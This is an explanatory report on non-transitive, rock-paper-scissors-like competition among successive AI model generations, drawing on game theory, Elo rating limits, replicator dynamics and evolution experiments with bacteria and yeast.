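# Non-transitive competition among successive AI model generations: cycles, forgetting and diversity

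## What it means for one model to beat another, and how the order can loop

Competition is non-transitive when its results don't fit into a single order of strength, as when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. Biologists find the same pattern in evolving populations, and computer scientists find it among programs that learn by competing. This matters in machine learning because developers often train a new model against older ones, or test whether it beats the previous one. If the order loops, each model can beat the one before it, and the latest can still lose to a much older version.

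A generation is one saved version of a model in a sequence where developers train each version from, or against, earlier ones. Training adjusts a neural network's numerical weights in many small steps, and developers can save a copy at any point, so two generations may be an hour or a year apart.

Models compete in training in three ways. They can play a game that has a winner, such as Go or StarCraft. A judge, either a person or another language model, can pick the better of two language models' replies to the same prompt, which is the running example in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026). Finally, one model can attack while another defends, as when a program searches for prompts that draw dangerous advice out of a chatbot and developers then train the chatbot to resist them. Defenders never face each other, so a new defender can only be compared with an old one by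 testing both against the same attacks. In all three settings, a model's score depends on its opponents. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020), which deals with programs that evolve attacks on computer systems and defences against them, concludes from this that such training has no exact measure of fitness.

### Win rates, payoff matrices and equilibrium

A model's win rate against another is the share of their encounters that it wins, with a draw usually counting as half a win. One model "beats" another if its win rate is above 50%, a convention that *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) states formally. A model that wins 70% of its games against another and loses the other 30% therefore beats it.

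A payoff matrix is a table giving the result of every strategy or model against every other. For rock-paper-scissors it looks like this, with each row showing how often the strategy on the left wins:

| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Paper | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Scissors | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A payoff matrix is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. It is non-transitive, or cyclic, if it contains a loop anywhere. A game is fully cyclic if all the players can be lined up so that each beats the next and the last beats the first. Bertrand and colleagues argue that real games lie somewhere between the transitive and fully cyclic extremes.

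The best response to an opponent is the strategy that does best against it. Paper is the best response to rock. The opponent can also mix strategies. If it plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, paper is still the best response and scores 62.5%.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly random mixtures, from which no player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who both choose rock are not in equilibrium, because either would do better by switching to paper. They are in equilibrium if each chooses among the three options at random with equal probability, because every reply to that mixture scores exactly 50% on average. In a transitive game, the equilibrium is to play the strongest strategy. When the order loops, there may be no strongest strategy, and the equilibrium mixture is the nearest substitute. It is a cautious choice, because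 it only breaks even against a player who always chooses rock, whereas always choosing paper would win every game.

### Scoring each model with one number

Most rankings of players and models compress the payoff matrix into one score each. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo published in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. It makes the win probability a logistic function (an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1) of the difference in scores:

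P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Elo ratings, used in chess, follow the same curve on a different scale. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 points means 76%. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and more if the result was unexpected. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the replies of language models, has also used Elo. Much of preference optimization, which trains a model to give the answers that judges prefer, also uses the Bradley-Terry formula. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists loops in human preferences as one of the ways the formula fails to match reality.

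Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and every pair plays equally often. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proved that Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted average win rate equals its actual average. Here every model's actual average is 50%, because it wins 70% against one opponent and 30% against the other. If the ratings differed, the formula would predict an average above 50% for the highest-rated model, so all three ratings must be equal. Equal ratings predict 50% for every match, which is wrong by 20 percentage points for every pairing, and more games would not reduce the error.

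A 70% win rate corresponds to an Elo lead of about 147 points. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A at that rate, the three leads add up to put A about 440 points above itself, which is impossible. Scores can reproduce a payoff matrix exactly only if the leads around every such cycle add up to zero.

The tie in this example depends on the schedule. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that the ratings have exactly one resting point for a given schedule, as long as the matches link all the players together. They also proved that different schedules can give different resting points when one score per player cannot reproduce the matrix. If C is the oldest model, B came next and A is the newest, and the developer tests each model only against its predecessor, the ratings come out at −147 for C, 0 for B and +147 for A. These ratings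 imply that A would beat C about 84% of the time, but the true figure is 30%. If the developer had skipped the match between A and B and played the other two, B would be on top and A at the bottom.

A poor fit does not prove that there is a loop. Bertrand and colleagues describe a family of games in which one player narrowly beats two others, and the runner-up beats the weakest by a wide margin. Suppose the best player wins 55% of games against each rival, and the runner-up wins 95% against the weakest. The order is transitive, but the runner-up wins 70% of its games on average, compared with 55% for the best player, so Elo ranks the runner-up first.

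The cyclic component is the part of a payoff matrix that no single strength score per player can explain. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that every two-player game with interchangeable roles, where one side's gain is the other's loss, splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the 70% example, the transitive part is zero. The 55-and-95 example has a cyclic component but no loop. A loop always implies a cyclic component, and that component is large when a set of comparisons contains many short loops. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that fitting Bradley-Terry in that case may give unstable or distorted rankings.

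Richer models can represent a loop by giving each player a short list of numbers, either alongside a single score or in place of it. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) discusses a version for language-model answers that assigns a score to each pair of answers being compared.

### Loops among real programs

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues found a loop in published results for Go programs. One variant of AlphaGo used its value network, which estimates who is winning, and another used its policy network, which proposes moves. The value variant beat the policy variant 70% of the time, the policy variant won every game against an older program called Zen, and Zen beat the value variant 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. An extended rating with three numbers per program predicted all three correctly, but a better fit would be expected when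 eight programs get three numbers each to describe 28 pairings. The loop involves two variants of one program and an outside rival, so it does not show a generation losing to its ancestor.

*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to that. It compares three successive versions of a xiangqi (Chinese chess) program trained by self-play, meaning against its own current or recent version. The versions are labelled by colour. Black beat red 62% of the time, red beat blue 54%, and blue beat black 63%. (The paper names red as the winner of the last pairing, but that would contradict the first figure, and the loop it describes needs blue to win.) Each pair played at least 100 games. With 100 games the sampling error is about five percentage points, so the 54% could easily come from two evenly matched versions, in which case there is no loop.

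These figures are stronger evidence for a cyclic component than for the loop itself. Going around the circuit, the three win rates are 12, 4 and 13 points above 50%. If only differences in strength mattered, these signed distances would sum to zero, but they sum to 29, more than three times the sampling error of the sum. No strength score can account for this excess, which averages nearly 10 points per match, while the strongest and weakest of the three models differ by less than 6 points in strength. However, this is a single trio that the paper presents as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such trios are.

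In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved that Go contains a loop at least 2^1000 strategies long. Players can signal to each other through their early moves, before the result is settled, so one can write strategies that identify each other and then play so that the winner is the one listed in a prearranged table. No sensible player would do this, and Czarnecki and colleagues note that the strategies in these loops are weak. They hypothesise more broadly that loops are most common at middling skill and become rarer towards the very best and very worst play, which gives the space of strategies the shape of a spinning top. They found this shape in nine real games.

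Li and colleagues also found non-transitivity in more than 10,000 records of human xiangqi, where three-way loops were most common around average win rates of 40% to 60%. This is partly because a player who beats nearly everybody loses to hardly anyone, and so can belong to few loops.

### Cycles, forgetting and diversity

A loop in a payoff matrix is a property of a fixed set of models. How such a loop affects repeated training is a separate question. The outcomes to look for are cycles, forgetting and lasting diversity, which are distinct but can occur together.

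Training goes in a cycle when it returns to abandoned strategies. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) describes how this happens between two populations, such as the predator and prey robots in its experiments. Suppose the predators' tactic works against the prey's current escape. The prey switch to a second escape that defeats this tactic, and the predators find a second tactic that works against the new escape. But the prey's original escape happens to defeat the second tactic, so the prey return to it, and the predators then return to their original tactic. Each of the four changes was an improvement against the current opponent, but together they brought both populations back to where they started.

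Forgetting means losing the ability to handle an opponent or attack that an earlier version could handle, and it can happen without a cycle. Suppose the first generation of a chatbot resists 95% of attacks of a certain type. Attackers move on to a new type, the developers train the second generation on the new type alone, and resistance to the old attacks falls to 40%. If nobody tries the old attacks again, nothing in training pushes later generations to relearn the defence. They can keep improving against newer attacks while remaining weak against the old ones, without training ever returning to an earlier strategy. In Simione and Nolfi's terms, the chatbot makes local progress, against its current opponents, without historical progress, against past ones. Global progress, against all possible opponents, is harder still. A single model that cycles in rock-paper-scissors, however, must also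 forget, because when it gives up paper for scissors it loses its answer to rock.

Diversity is a property of a population. A large population might contain unequal numbers of members that always play rock, always play paper or always play scissors. If winners multiply, the three shares can rise and fall in turn without any of them dying out. The replicator equation describes this motion by tying each share's growth to its advantage over the average. The cycle keeps the population diverse, because when one strategy becomes common, the strategy that beats it wins more often and spreads. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) accordingly counts non-transitivity as sometimes a benefit. Yet each member is a poor player, since it is certain to lose to anyone who knows its one move. A single model that switches from rock to paper to scissors also cycles, but it has no diversity at any moment.

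A population of different models is not necessarily diverse in a way that matters for competition. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues proposed a measure called effective diversity, which counts only the models in the population's Nash equilibrium and depends on how strongly they beat one another. If one model beats all the others, the population's effective diversity is zero, however much the models differ in style.

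## How cyclic competition moves a population

The simplest account of how cyclic competition changes a population assumes that each member always plays one strategy, members meet at random, and successful strategies become more common. Sigmund (2011) notes in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory* that strategies can spread through inheritance or learning, so the account covers people who copy a winning habit as well as bacteria that divide. These assumptions lead to the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978.

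### The replicator equation

Let f_i be the average payoff of type i, measured as a growth rate. If the type has n_i members, their number increases at the rate f_i × n_i. The whole population grows at the average of these rates, weighted by each type's share. A type's share, x_i, therefore rises if the type grows faster than the population and falls if it grows more slowly:

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − average f)

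Under this equation, a type that has died out stays at a share of zero. The equation treats time as continuous. The step-by-step version can behave differently, and this report discusses it later along with repeated preference optimization.

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth a, a loss cost b and a tie count for nothing. Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the shares of rock, paper and scissors. Rock gains a whenever it meets scissors and loses b whenever it meets paper, and the other two follow the same pattern:

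f₁ = a x₃ − b x₂

f₂ = a x₁ − b x₃

f₃ = a x₂ − b x₁

Every meeting between different types produces one win and one loss, so the average payoff is (a − b)(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁).

The product x₁x₂x₃ is a convenient measure of how evenly mixed the population is. It peaks at 1/27 when each type has a third of the population, and it is zero if any type is missing. The logarithm of each share changes at the rate f_i − average f, so the logarithm of the product changes at the sum of these three rates. The payoffs f₁, f₂ and f₃ add up to a − b, because the shares add up to one. Subtracting three times the average leaves

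d/dt log(x₁x₂x₃) = (a − b)(1 − 3(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁))

The second bracket equals half the sum of the squared differences between the shares. It is positive for every mixture except the even one, where it is zero, so the sign of a − b determines whether the product rises or falls. If a = b, the product never changes and the population orbits the even mixture forever. If a is larger, the product rises and the population spirals in to equal thirds. If b is larger, the product falls and the population spirals out towards the edges, where one type or another is close to extinction.

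Real contests rarely have three equal wins and three equal losses. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) gives a theorem by Christopher Zeeman that covers the general case. The population spirals inward if the product of the three gains is larger than the product of the three losses, and outward if it is smaller.

When models compete only for wins, one side's gain equals the other's loss, so a = b. In this borderline case, the payoffs neither stabilize nor destabilize the mixture.

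### One trajectory

If a population starts with 60% rock, 30% paper and 10% scissors, and a = b = 1, each type's share swings between about 9% and 67%, and the population repeatedly returns to its starting point. With a = 2 and b = 1, the swings shrink and each type ends with a third of the population.

With a = 1 and b = 2, the swings grow. For this case, the table lists the times when a rising type becomes as common as the type it is replacing. In one unit of time, a type that wins every encounter multiplies about 2.7-fold.

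| Time | Types that are level | Remaining type | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | rock and paper | scissors | 7.5% |
| 3.8 | paper and scissors | rock | 2.6% |
| 7.9 | scissors and rock | paper | 0.35% |
| 14 | rock and paper | scissors | about 1 in 15,000 |
| 24 | paper and scissors | rock | about 1 in 40 million |
| 42 | scissors and rock | paper | less than 1 in 100 trillion |

The gaps between these moments lengthen from about 3 units to 18, and the ratio of each gap to the previous one approaches 2. The case where nearly everyone plays rock shows why. Paper wins almost every encounter and grows at rate a, while scissors loses almost every encounter and shrinks at rate b. Since b is twice a, scissors shrinks a millionfold in the time paper takes to grow a thousandfold. Scissors takes over next, but it has to grow twice as far as paper did on a logarithmic scale, which takes twice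 as long.

On a closed orbit, each type's share averages a third over time, which is the Nash equilibrium of the game, even though the population never settles there. When losses outweigh gains, each new period of dominance is long compared with all the time before it, so the running average need not settle, as Hofbauer and Sigmund point out.

### May and Leonard's endless slowing

In 1975 May and Leonard found this slowing in a standard model of three species that compete for the same resources. The first species grows at the rate 1 − n₁ − αn₂ − βn₃ per member, where n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the sizes of the three populations. α and β measure how strongly the second and third species limit its growth, compared with its own members. The other two species follow the same equation with the roles rotated.

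If α is above 1 and β is below 1, each species displaces one rival and is displaced by the other. The shares then follow the replicator equation, apart from a change in speed, with a gain of a = 1 − β and a loss of b = α − 1. The loss exceeds the gain when α + β > 2. *Seasonal Forcing in Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Dynamics* (2026) gives the same threshold. Above it, the population approaches the cycle along the edges, and below it, the three species settle into coexistence.

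Mathematicians call this route along the edges a heteroclinic cycle, meaning a loop that connects several resting points. Here, each resting point is a state in which one species makes up the whole population. Nothing changes while the other two are absent, but the state is unstable because even a tiny number of the species that beats the resident will grow. The population passes closer to each of these states on every lap and so takes longer to leave. May and Leonard therefore described oscillations of limited size in which each cycle takes longer than the last.

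They didn't think real animals would do this. "Biologically, the behavior (produced by the model) is nonsense," they wrote, in a passage that *Heteroclinic cycling and extinction in May-Leonard models with demographic stochasticity* (Barendregt and Thomas, 2021) quotes. In a differential equation, a species can shrink to a millionth of an animal and then recover. But in a population of one million following the trajectory in the table, rock would have died out by time 24. With no rock left to beat it, scissors would then eliminate paper.

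### How chance removes types for good

Barendregt and Thomas replaced the smooth equation with random births and deaths of whole individuals. In a simulated habitat with room for about 30 members of a single species, two of the three species soon died out, and the third died out later. They prove that this version of the model always ends in total extinction. In a second version, where members die only through competition, the last species survives indefinitely. Both versions follow the same smooth equation on average, so that equation alone doesn't determine the final outcome.

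Chance also destroys diversity in the balanced case. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006), in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, studied a population of fixed size N in which two random members meet and the winner replaces the loser with a copy of itself. The smooth equation for this contest has closed orbits, and nothing pulls the population back to an orbit it has left. Chance therefore moves it from orbit to orbit until one type disappears. Starting from equal thirds, this takes about 0.62 × N rounds on average, where one round gives each member about one contest. For 1,000 members, that is about 620 rounds. A larger population delays the loss in proportion to its size but does not prevent it.

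If a win gains more than a loss costs, a large population is much better protected against losing a type. Claussen and Traulsen (2008), in *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations*, calculated a critical population size above which the pull towards the even mixture is on average stronger than the random drift outwards. In one of their models, members compare payoffs in pairs and may switch to the other's strategy. The critical size is then 21 / (w(1 − s)), where s is the cost of a loss when a win is worth 1, and w, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly payoffs affect who copies whom. With s = 0.8 and w = 0.45, the threshold is about 233 members. The threshold grows without limit as s approaches 1, the balanced case. A type can still die out above the threshold, but only through an unusually long run of bad luck.

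Side-blotched lizards in North America seem to have payoffs of the protective kind. Orange-throated males hold large territories with several females, and yellow-throated males sneak in to mate. Blue-throated males successfully guard a single female against sneakers but lose to orange-throated males once sneakers are rare. Claussen and Traulsen report that gains exceed losses in field estimates of the payoffs, and their critical population size for these payoffs can be as low as 20 animals.

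A small supply of newcomers can also keep the cycle going. Barendregt and Thomas studied a related model of nerve cells in which inactive cells occasionally switch on by themselves, so no group stays at zero. The groups kept taking turns, and the average length of a cycle stayed finite. Mutation between types can have a similar effect. *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations* (2015) found that the population can settle into a stable oscillation instead of drifting ever closer to losing a type.

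### Three strains of bacteria, mixed and unmixed

All of these models assume that any individual can meet any other. Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested how much this assumption matters in 2002 with three strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. One strain produces a toxin, called a colicin, that kills the second, sensitive strain but not the third, resistant one. The resistant strain outgrows the producer because it doesn't carry the toxin genes, which slow growth. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance alters membrane proteins that also take in nutrients. In one-on-one tests in liquid, the resistant strain grew about 1.9 times as fast as the producer but only about 0.6 times as fast as the sensitive strain.

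Kerr and colleagues put all three strains into each of three environments and moved a sample to fresh food every 24 hours. The first was a shaken flask of liquid, where any cells could meet. The second was a solid plate on which the bacteria grew in patches. At each transfer, the experimenters pressed the plate onto velvet, then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet to copy the pattern of patches. The third used the same kind of plate, but they pressed each one down several times at different angles to scramble the pattern.

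On the undisturbed plates, all three strains remained abundant for the full week, or about 66 bacterial generations. In the flasks, the sensitive strain and then the producer fell below detectable levels, leaving the resistant strain. The scrambled plates gave nearly the same result as the flasks, which rules out the explanation that liquid and solid food simply favour different strains. Photographs of the undisturbed plates showed resistant patches advancing into producer patches and producer patches advancing into sensitive ones. With local contact, a strain can lose in one place while it gains in another, so it does not come close to extinction everywhere at once.

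The experiment had three replicates per environment and stopped after a week because the sensitive strain had begun to produce resistant mutants. It shows that mixing speeds up the loss of diversity, but not how long diversity would last without mixing. The finding about mixing remains a standard result, and *Spatial structure* (Bäcker, Doekes and colleagues, 2026) uses it to introduce a review of microbial communities. The review also reports that most microbes interact only with neighbours within a few cell lengths, so the undisturbed plate is closer to most natural habitats than the flask is.

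Contact between types is not always local. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games*, point out that real animals migrate and real bacteria swim. According to *Spatiotemporal stability of periodic travelling waves in a heteroclinic-cycle model* (2019), models in which the types move about have a threshold of mobility. Below it the types coexist, and above it only one survives.

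### When the weakest strain wins

Liao, Miano and colleagues (2020) doubted that a week was long enough to show lasting coexistence. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions among strains of E. coli* describes a loop of three strains they engineered so that they could measure the strength of each attack. Each strain makes a different toxin and is immune to its own and one other. The red strain kills green, green kills blue, and blue kills red. In paired contests on plates, red eliminated green before day 5, green eliminated blue by day 6, and blue needed 7 days to eliminate red. Red was therefore the strongest attacker and blue the weakest.

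When all three strains grew together on plates, blue usually took over. This might have been because blue attacked red, the strongest strain, or because blue itself was the weakest. Liao and colleagues tested these explanations by swapping the immunity genes, which reversed the loop without changing the toxins' strength. Green now attacked red, but blue still won, which favors the second explanation.

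The weak strain benefits from killing its victim slowly. In the original loop, blue barely slows red down, so red spreads quickly and wipes out green, the only strain that could kill blue. Blue then faces red alone and slowly beats it. A strain that was better at killing its victim would be removing the strain that protects it from its own attacker.

Blue did not win every time. In the first set of plates, which started from randomly scattered cells at five densities, all three strains survived on one plate for the full 30 days. A small patch of green cells had escaped red's first attack and later spread into blue territory. Each density had only one plate, which is too few to estimate how often such an escape happens. In a computer model on a 150 × 150 grid, the weakest strain won when the middle strain was nearly as strong as the strongest. The middle strain usually won when it was nearly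 as weak as the weakest, and all three could coexist when its strength was in between. Starting the strains in separate clusters made coexistence possible over a wider range of strengths than starting them in an alternating grid.

A loop in paired tests may not produce visible cycles. Kuhn, Junier and colleagues (2023), in *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains*, grew a toxin producer, a resistant strain and a sensitive strain for two weeks in small 3D-printed chambers with a constant flow of food. They ran five chambers under each of six combinations of food and flow. Separate tests of growth and toxin production indicated that the strains met the conditions for a loop, but the chambers showed neither clear cycles nor long-term coexistence. The producer made up more than 80% of the population after the first day in food rich in amino acids,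 but never passed 10% in food poor in them. Simulations suggested that the toxin may have spread too quickly for cycles to form. A toxin that travels far affects distant cells as well as neighbours, so competition is no longer local even if the cells stay put.

### How rarely evolution builds a loop

The experiments above began with three strains that researchers had selected or built to form a loop. *Why is cyclic dominance so rare?* (Park, Pichugin and Traulsen, 2020) examined whether evolution produces such trios by itself, using simulated populations that began with a single type and acquired new ones by mutation. All types had the same basic birth and death rates and differed only in how well they survived encounters with each other. A mutant inherited its parent's payoffs against every other type, with a random change added to each. Any member could meet any other, and higher payoffs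 came with no disadvantage.

In the simulations, only about 3.3% of the trios in which every pair had a clear winner formed a loop. A clear winner is a type that can invade the other and resist invasion in return. Drawing all the payoffs at random gives 7.7%, more than twice the share that evolution produced. Tossing a coin for the direction of each contest would give 25%, because two of the eight possible patterns are loops, but this is a less fair baseline because the three contests depend on some of the same payoffs.

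Loops and other trios both lasted about five mutation events on average, so loops must be scarce because they rarely form. Park and colleagues attribute this to inheritance. A mutant resembles its parent, so it tends to beat the types its parent beat and lose to those its parent lost to. In a loop, however, any two members must have opposite results against the third. The share of loops was only about 2% when the simulation began with two unrelated types and derived the third from one of them. It could reach almost 17% when the three lineages had long evolved separately.

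Field evidence also suggests that loops are rare. Park and colleagues cite a study of 20 bacterial strains from a single grain of soil, in which only 3 of almost 1,000 trios formed a loop. Their own simulations showed no link between a population's diversity and its chance of containing a loop; the diversity came from rapid mutation. These results weaken the case for cyclic competition as a general explanation of why so many types coexist in nature. They do not contradict the experiments on plates, because the model leaves out spatial structure, and Park and colleagues expect that local contact might make loops more common.

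Successive versions of a model are also close relatives, so by this argument they should form fewer loops than models from unrelated developers. But mutations in the simulation were random, whereas training can change a model specifically to beat its latest opponent, which may create loops among related models that random mutation would seldom produce.

### When a loop keeps its members

Cyclic competition preserves diversity if something helps declining types recover before they die out. In a large enough population, they will recover if types gain more from wins than they lose from defeats. Local interaction or a steady supply of newcomers can also help them recover. Otherwise, cyclic competition tends to destroy diversity, because each takeover brings some type close to extinction, and a chance decline can then eliminate it permanently.

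When models compete only for wins, the payoffs do not help keep every strategy in the population. By the estimate of 0.62 × N rounds, 100 models split evenly among three strategies would lose one strategy after about 62 rounds of replacing losers with copies of winners. Unlike bacteria, however, a losing model can be saved by its developers and brought back later.

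## How descendants come to lose to their ancestors

The bacterial strains in the previous section competed side by side. A loop can also form within a single line of descent. One type evolves into a second that replaces it, the second evolves into a third that replaces it, and the third loses to the first. Successive versions of a model are closer to this case, because each develops from the one before and usually replaces it.

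Biologists can rarely look for such loops in nature, because the ancestor is extinct by the time the descendant exists. In the laboratory, they can freeze live samples of an evolving population at intervals and thaw them later, much as developers save copies of a model.

### The yeast that lost to its ancestor

In *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020) describe a loop of this kind. Their laboratory had grown about 600 populations of baker's yeast for 1,000 generations, at ten a day. In one population, yeast from the end of the experiment unexpectedly lost to the original ancestor in direct competition. They then grew clones, each descended from a single cell, from frozen samples of generations 0, 335 and 1,000. At each of the two later generations, a new set of mutations had just taken over the population, so nearly all its cells were alike.

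In contests lasting 50 generations, the generation-335 clone was 3.8% fitter than the ancestor, and the generation-1,000 clone was 1.2% fitter than the generation-335 clone. Fitness here is the rate at which the ratio between two competitors changes, so an advantage of 3.8% multiplies the ratio nearly sevenfold over 50 generations. The generation-1,000 clone often lost to the ancestor, although it would have been about 5% fitter if the two gains had added up.

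The cause was a virus that lives inside yeast cells and passes to a cell's offspring when it divides, but does not infect new cells. The virus carries the gene for a toxin that kills other yeast, and an unfinished form of the same toxin makes the cell immune. At the start of the experiment every cell made the toxin and was immune to it, so the toxin gave no cell an advantage. By generation 335 the population had stopped making the toxin but was still immune. With no toxin around, a cell that lost its immunity suffered no harm. By generation 1,000 the immunity had gone too, so the descendants had no protection against the toxin that the thawed ancestor still made.

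Buskirk and colleagues checked this explanation by removing the virus from the ancestor and repeating the contest. The generation-1,000 clone won by 4.3%, whatever the starting proportions. Its other mutations had made it a better competitor, and the ancestor had been winning only because of the toxin.

A toxin is worthless when all competitors are resistant, as Greig and Ono (2021) stress in *Failure to progress*, a commentary on the experiment, but the yeast gained no measurable advantage from no longer making it. When Buskirk and colleagues put the generation-335 virus, which makes no toxin, into virus-free ancestral cells, those cells did no better than ancestors with the original virus. The change instead benefited the virus, whose variants compete to be copied among the hundred or so virus particles in a yeast cell.

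To isolate that competition, the experimenters created cells containing both the original virus and a variant that made no toxin. They restarted each line from a single cell every two days, seven times in all, which left cells little opportunity to compete. Every line lost the ability to kill. Buskirk and colleagues suspect that immunity disappeared in the same way, although they did not test that step directly. The defence could therefore disappear even if keeping it did not harm the cells, as long as other changes were under way and nothing eliminated the cells without it.

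### A loop without a cycle

If the descendants began above a certain share of the population, they won despite having no immunity, because fewer ancestral cells produced less toxin. A payoff matrix with a single number for this pairing would be incomplete, because the winner also depends on the starting mixture.

For the same reason, the loop alone would not make the population cycle. The ancestor can win a contest that an experimenter sets up, but a few ancestral cells in a large population of descendants would make too little toxin to take over. In the terms of the first section, the yeast had forgotten a defence without returning to an earlier strategy.

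Of 142 populations descended from the same ancestor, about half had lost some or all of their killing ability by generation 1,000, and about 10% had lost both killing and immunity. None lost immunity while it could still kill, and neither ability came back once lost, apart from some noise in the scoring. These losses were not all independent. Buskirk and colleagues sequenced the viruses of 57 populations whose killing ability or immunity had changed, and 42 of them carried one of three mutations that were probably already present in the founding culture. They measured the complete loop in only one population, so the 10% figure is the share that became vulnerable to the ancestor's toxin. Some of those populations might still have beaten the ancestor overall.

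Greig and Ono consider this the first demonstration that the members of a loop can replace each other within one lineage. They doubt that such replacement depends on two sets of genes, one in the yeast and one in the virus. An imaginary population of rocks could evolve into paper and then into scissors, which would lose to their distant ancestors, the rocks.

### Doubts about the 1983 yeast experiment

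In 1983, Paquin and Adams had already reported what seemed to be such a loop in yeast growing in chemostats, vessels with a constant inflow of food and outflow of culture. According to the summary in *Long-term experimental evolution in Escherichia coli. XI* (de Visser and Lenski, 2002), every later sample beat the one immediately before it, but fitness against the original strain sometimes declined.

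Buskirk and colleagues doubt that these samples formed a line of descent. In large populations, several beneficial mutations usually spread at once in competing lineages, so a clone from generation 200 may be a cousin of the clone from generation 100 rather than its descendant. Paquin and Adams had assumed, as most biologists then did, that beneficial mutations arise and take over a population one at a time.

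The reported takeovers also seem too fast. Paquin and Adams counted four in 245 generations in one kind of yeast and six in 305 generations in another. The strongest beneficial mutations known under these conditions give an advantage of about 30%, and even they would need at least 150 generations to take over a population of that size. Four in succession would need about 600 generations. Buskirk and colleagues conclude that the loop was real but was between branches that coexisted. Someone could make the same mistake with models by treating two saved copies from different branches of a project as parent and child.

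### When successive gains do add up

The strongest evidence against loops as a normal result of evolution comes from Richard Lenski's long-term experiment, in which twelve populations of *E. coli* have evolved separately in a weak sugar solution since 1988. Their fitness relative to the ancestor rose quickly at first and then more slowly. De Visser and Lenski asked whether evolution had really slowed down or whether comparisons with the ancestor had become misleading. If competition was non-transitive, the bacteria might still have been beating their recent predecessors by as much as ever.

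They took 21 samples from one population, spaced 1,000 generations apart, and competed each against five clones spaced 5,000 generations apart. With three repeats, that made 315 contests. If one strength score per version is enough to predict the results, changing the opponent should shift them all by the same amount on a logarithmic scale. The results fit this pattern almost exactly, with scores for the samples and the clones explaining more than 93% of the variation. Effects specific to particular pairings, where a cyclic component would appear, explained less than 2%, no more than chance would produce, so evolution really had slowed down.

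The test covered only one population, and Lenski had designed the environment to minimize interactions between bacteria. Within those limits, it is much more thorough than the yeast study and shows that thousands of generations of competition need not produce a loop.

Bacteria from the same experiment also show that a defence can survive without being tested, depending on what else the same genes do. Six of the populations spent nearly 45,000 generations without exposure to a virus, and all six stayed completely resistant to a virus called T6. The mutation responsible was slightly beneficial even without the virus, so there was no pressure to undo it. All six became more vulnerable to a mutant form of T6, but most became resistant to an unrelated virus they had never encountered. They had shut down an unused system for taking in sugar, and the unrelated virus needed part of that system to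 enter the cell.

More precise measurements have since revealed small departures from a single scale of strength. In *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025) built bacteria carrying one or two of five beneficial mutations from the early generations of Lenski's experiment. They competed these mutants with the ancestor and with each other, with one strain starting at about 1%, 20%, 80% or 99% of the mixture. In about 80% of the pairs, a strain's advantage depended on how common it was, and usually shrank as the strain spread.

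Ascensao and colleagues then checked whether the fitness differences were additive. If one mutant beats the ancestor by 10% and another beats it by 4%, the first should beat the second by 6%. They call any departure from the expected difference non-transitivity, and in several combinations it was around 20% in either direction. They measured fitness per daily growth cycle, which is between six and seven generations, so 20% per cycle is about 3% per generation, similar in size to the gains in the yeast study.

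As the first section explained, such a departure does not have to be a loop. If the second mutant in the example beat the first by 14%, the result would be 20 points from the prediction, but the order would still be consistent. The finding is therefore evidence of a cyclic component, but it does not show that descendants lose to their ancestors.

Ascensao and colleagues explain much of the effect by a mechanism that also makes loops less likely. Both strains live on the same sugar, and the faster grower gains on the other only until the sugar runs out. If the ancestor grows at a rate of 1.0 per hour and the mutant at 1.1, sugar that lasts 8 hours when the ancestor dominates lasts only about 7.3 hours when the mutant dominates. The mutant's total advantage is about 9% smaller once it is common, but it still wins in both cases, because running out of sugar sooner cannot reverse the result.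 If this were the only interaction, the faster grower would win every contest and there could be no loop. In two pairs, however, the advantage passed from one strain to the other depending on which was rare, so other interactions must also affect those pairs.

### Testing against past and future opponents

When two populations evolve against each other, their current results are little guide to how either one is changing. A parasite that infects half its hosts today and half in ten years may have changed completely, if the hosts changed as well. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains that infection rates between contemporaries can stay flat because each side adapts to offset the other's adaptations. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay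 in the same place.

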